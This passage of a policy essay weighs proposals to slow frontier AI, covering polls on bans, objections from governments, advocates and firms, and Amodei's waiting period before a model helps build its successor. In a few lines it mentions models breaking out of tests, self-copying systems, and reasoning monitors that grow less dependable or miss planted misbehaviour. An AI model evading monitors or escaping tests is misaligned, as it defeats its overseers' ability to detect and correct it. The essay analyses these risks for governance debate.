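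The drafters did get support from staff at rival companies. By rough estimates based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Nolan also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

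Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. Its first sentence says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge will probably collapse, and who begin their joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes. He also noted that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while a signatory might mean AI that replaces humanity.

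Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to leave it that way. The ambiguity does less harm here than in a list of prohibitions, because people worried about either danger need the same tools to check that a rival has slowed down. Sunstein, like Stix and Maas, recommends agreeing on narrow, practical steps of roughly this kind. The difficulty comes once the tools exist and somebody has to decide when to use them.

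### Polls on bans

The general public seems less troubled by prohibitions than companies are. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, a combined 64 per cent said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured the existing course of fast development with little regulation. The institute, which chose the question, campaigns for a prohibition.

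In January 2025 YouGov asked more than 2,000 British adults about two possible laws, on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. A law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release had 87 per cent support, and a law against developing AI smarter than humans had 60 per cent. Because the same sample answered both questions, the poll comes closer than the petitions to isolating how much support a ban loses. But the laws differ in more than specificity. The ban is also much more drastic, and "smarter than humans" is not a precise limit.

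Support for general rules is also high. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Seismic Foundation's poll from the same year, in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI. Many people probably support a ban when a pollster offers one but seldom think about the danger otherwise. Such support would help a government that had already decided to act, but it would put little pressure on one that had not. All four polls predate the incidents of summer 2026.

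No published experiment seems to have compared the same appeal with and without a specific prohibition. Social Change Lab's trial varied which harm people read about, and Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines. A researcher could fill the gap fairly cheaply by giving half the participants a general sentence about AI safety and the other half the same sentence plus a ban on self-copying systems, then asking both groups whether they would sign. It would be harder to recruit enough ministers and chief executives, whose answers matter most.

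### Objections from governments

Two days after the Global Call's launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and argued that nations should keep their independence. Trump repeated the rejection a year later, and his administration has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, he and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

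The Global Call's organisers partly answer this by saying that national governments would write any agreement into their own laws and punish violations themselves. Countries could even pass identical bans without a treaty, much as they did with the limit on growing embryos. But the organisers also want an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and Kratsios's objection applies to that body. Without it, each government would have to trust what the others said about their own laboratories, which a country that fears losing the AI race is unlikely to do.

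Many poorer countries object for a different reason. In their submissions to the UN dialogue in Geneva, they put help with developing and using AI first. A ban on self-replicating systems would not stop a clinic in Kenya from using AI to read X-rays, so in principle these countries could have both the ban and the help. But enforcing the ban might make AI harder for them to develop and use if it involved controls on chips or on models that anyone can download.

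The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Global Call's organisers cite as a precedent, promised states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. An AI treaty could likewise offer computing power or a share in testing the most capable models. None of the four appeals proposes such a trade, though it might win over more governments than a better definition of self-replication would.

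### Objections from advocates

Some researchers and campaigners think appeals about extreme risk sideline the people AI already harms. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of powerful future minds distracted from exploited workers, the taking of people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A ban limited to catastrophic risk would address none of these problems, and a government that passed one might think it had done enough.

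Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release for the extinction statement that governments need to confront the threat to human existence "as we grapple with immediate AI risks" such as misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support his view at the level of individuals, since reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people care less about present harms.

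The Global Call's organisers tried to bring in people from both camps. Kate Crawford, a scholar known for her work on AI's social and environmental costs, signed, as did the head of Reporters Without Borders and the Center for Digital Democracy. The breadth of the text, which leaves out the word "extinction", probably helped attract them, but it also made it harder to refuse later additions to the examples.

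### Objections from firms

Companies fear that a binding rule will hold them back while a rival carries on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. American companies and officials worry in particular about losing their lead to China. A great deal of money is also at stake. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

These are good reasons to refuse a unilateral limit, but they are much weaker when the limit is shared. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, said he does not know whether a slowdown will be needed but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". His colleague Geoff Penington named competition law as another obstacle, since regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. So even companies that want a common limit may need a government to impose it, or at least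 permit it.

### Company leaders ask for shared limits

Early in 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was fundamentally untenable. In June, Anthropic asked for an internationally coordinated way to pause. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

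OpenAI's leaders had made similar requests that month. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to do the right thing by human standards. He wanted to turn companies' safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hoped companies would often slow down voluntarily until such bars existed.

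Pachocki says plainly that development should stop at safety bars, but he describes them only in general terms, with no number or test. He does explain what a bar would have to measure. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and he reports that this is becoming less dependable. A regulator could in principle forbid further training once monitors missed more than a set share of planted misbehaviour, though Pachocki does not propose this.

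Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came closer to a prohibition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that companies should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Two weeks afterwards, CeSIA and its partners demanded a limit with almost the same condition. But Lehane also says that nobody is doing fully autonomous recursive self-improvement today, and a company loses little by promising to avoid something it cannot yet do, as the embryo researchers found for several decades. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

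OpenAI's plan for federal law had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it had described thresholds or the bodies that would assess them. The institute thought policymakers would have to do much of the remaining work. In a September letter, New York lawmakers asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). The employees had asked the federal government for much the same help in July, but none of these groups had offered to choose the limit they wanted.

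### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress write five principles into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's essay, that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

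| Proposal | What would have to stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, September | Development that fails a safety bar | The developer meets the bar, which nobody has set |
| Lehane, September | Fully autonomous self-improvement | "it can be done safely" |
| Amodei's proposal for the law, November | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days have passed |
| Anthropic's own wait, November | The same | 14 days have passed |

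The waiting period is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because an inspector with access to the company's records could check compliance by comparing two dates. Its scope is less certain. Anthropic will not use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which leaves it free to do safety research, but Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress. Someone also has to decide whether a model advances the frontier. Still, the waiting period is far easier to check than "until it can be done safely".

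Anthropic's promise also expires, so it delays self-improvement without forbidding it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the promise lame. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that the sensible thing is to stop but Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85.

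A rough calculation supports him. Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the older model can keep doing research during each one. If each new model works twice as fast as the one before, the older one does seven days' worth of the new one's work in that time, so each wait delays progress by only seven days, and all six delay it by 42. With the 90-day wait proposed for the law, the same calculation gives 270 days, or about nine months. That would be a useful amount of time, though nobody can say whether it would be enough.

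Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei also thinks one company's example might spread through hiring. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says that rivals soon take an interest in those practices. A definite waiting period is better suited to this process than a promise to be responsible, because a recruit can name it and a rival can copy it or offer a longer one.

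### Who gains from a limit

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post, in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), asks who stands to benefit most from them. This suspicion dates back to at least October 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting the state to write rules that suit a company and burden its competitors.

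Karpf (2026) makes a different complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that governments should regulate it. But he objects to letting Amodei set the pace because, in his view, Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public. A company in the lead may stay there if it persuades everyone to slow down.

Lehane replies that strict requirements should apply only to the few rich laboratories building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or small developers. He adds that these laboratories already set most of their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. That exemption protects small firms but does less for a company that is just catching up with the leaders, which would have to start paying for audits and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor.

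The charge that such rules favour large companies fits some rules better than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, so they favour the large one. A flat ban on releasing models that copy themselves doesn't require a large compliance department unless developers must also prove that their models cannot do so. The waiting period might even hurt the leader, because Anthropic's version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, and a company in second place could use its newest model immediately.

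Investors did not seem worried that Anthropic would lose much. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, but it fits Häggström's complaint that the limit is too small better than it fits the fear that the company had restricted itself too much.
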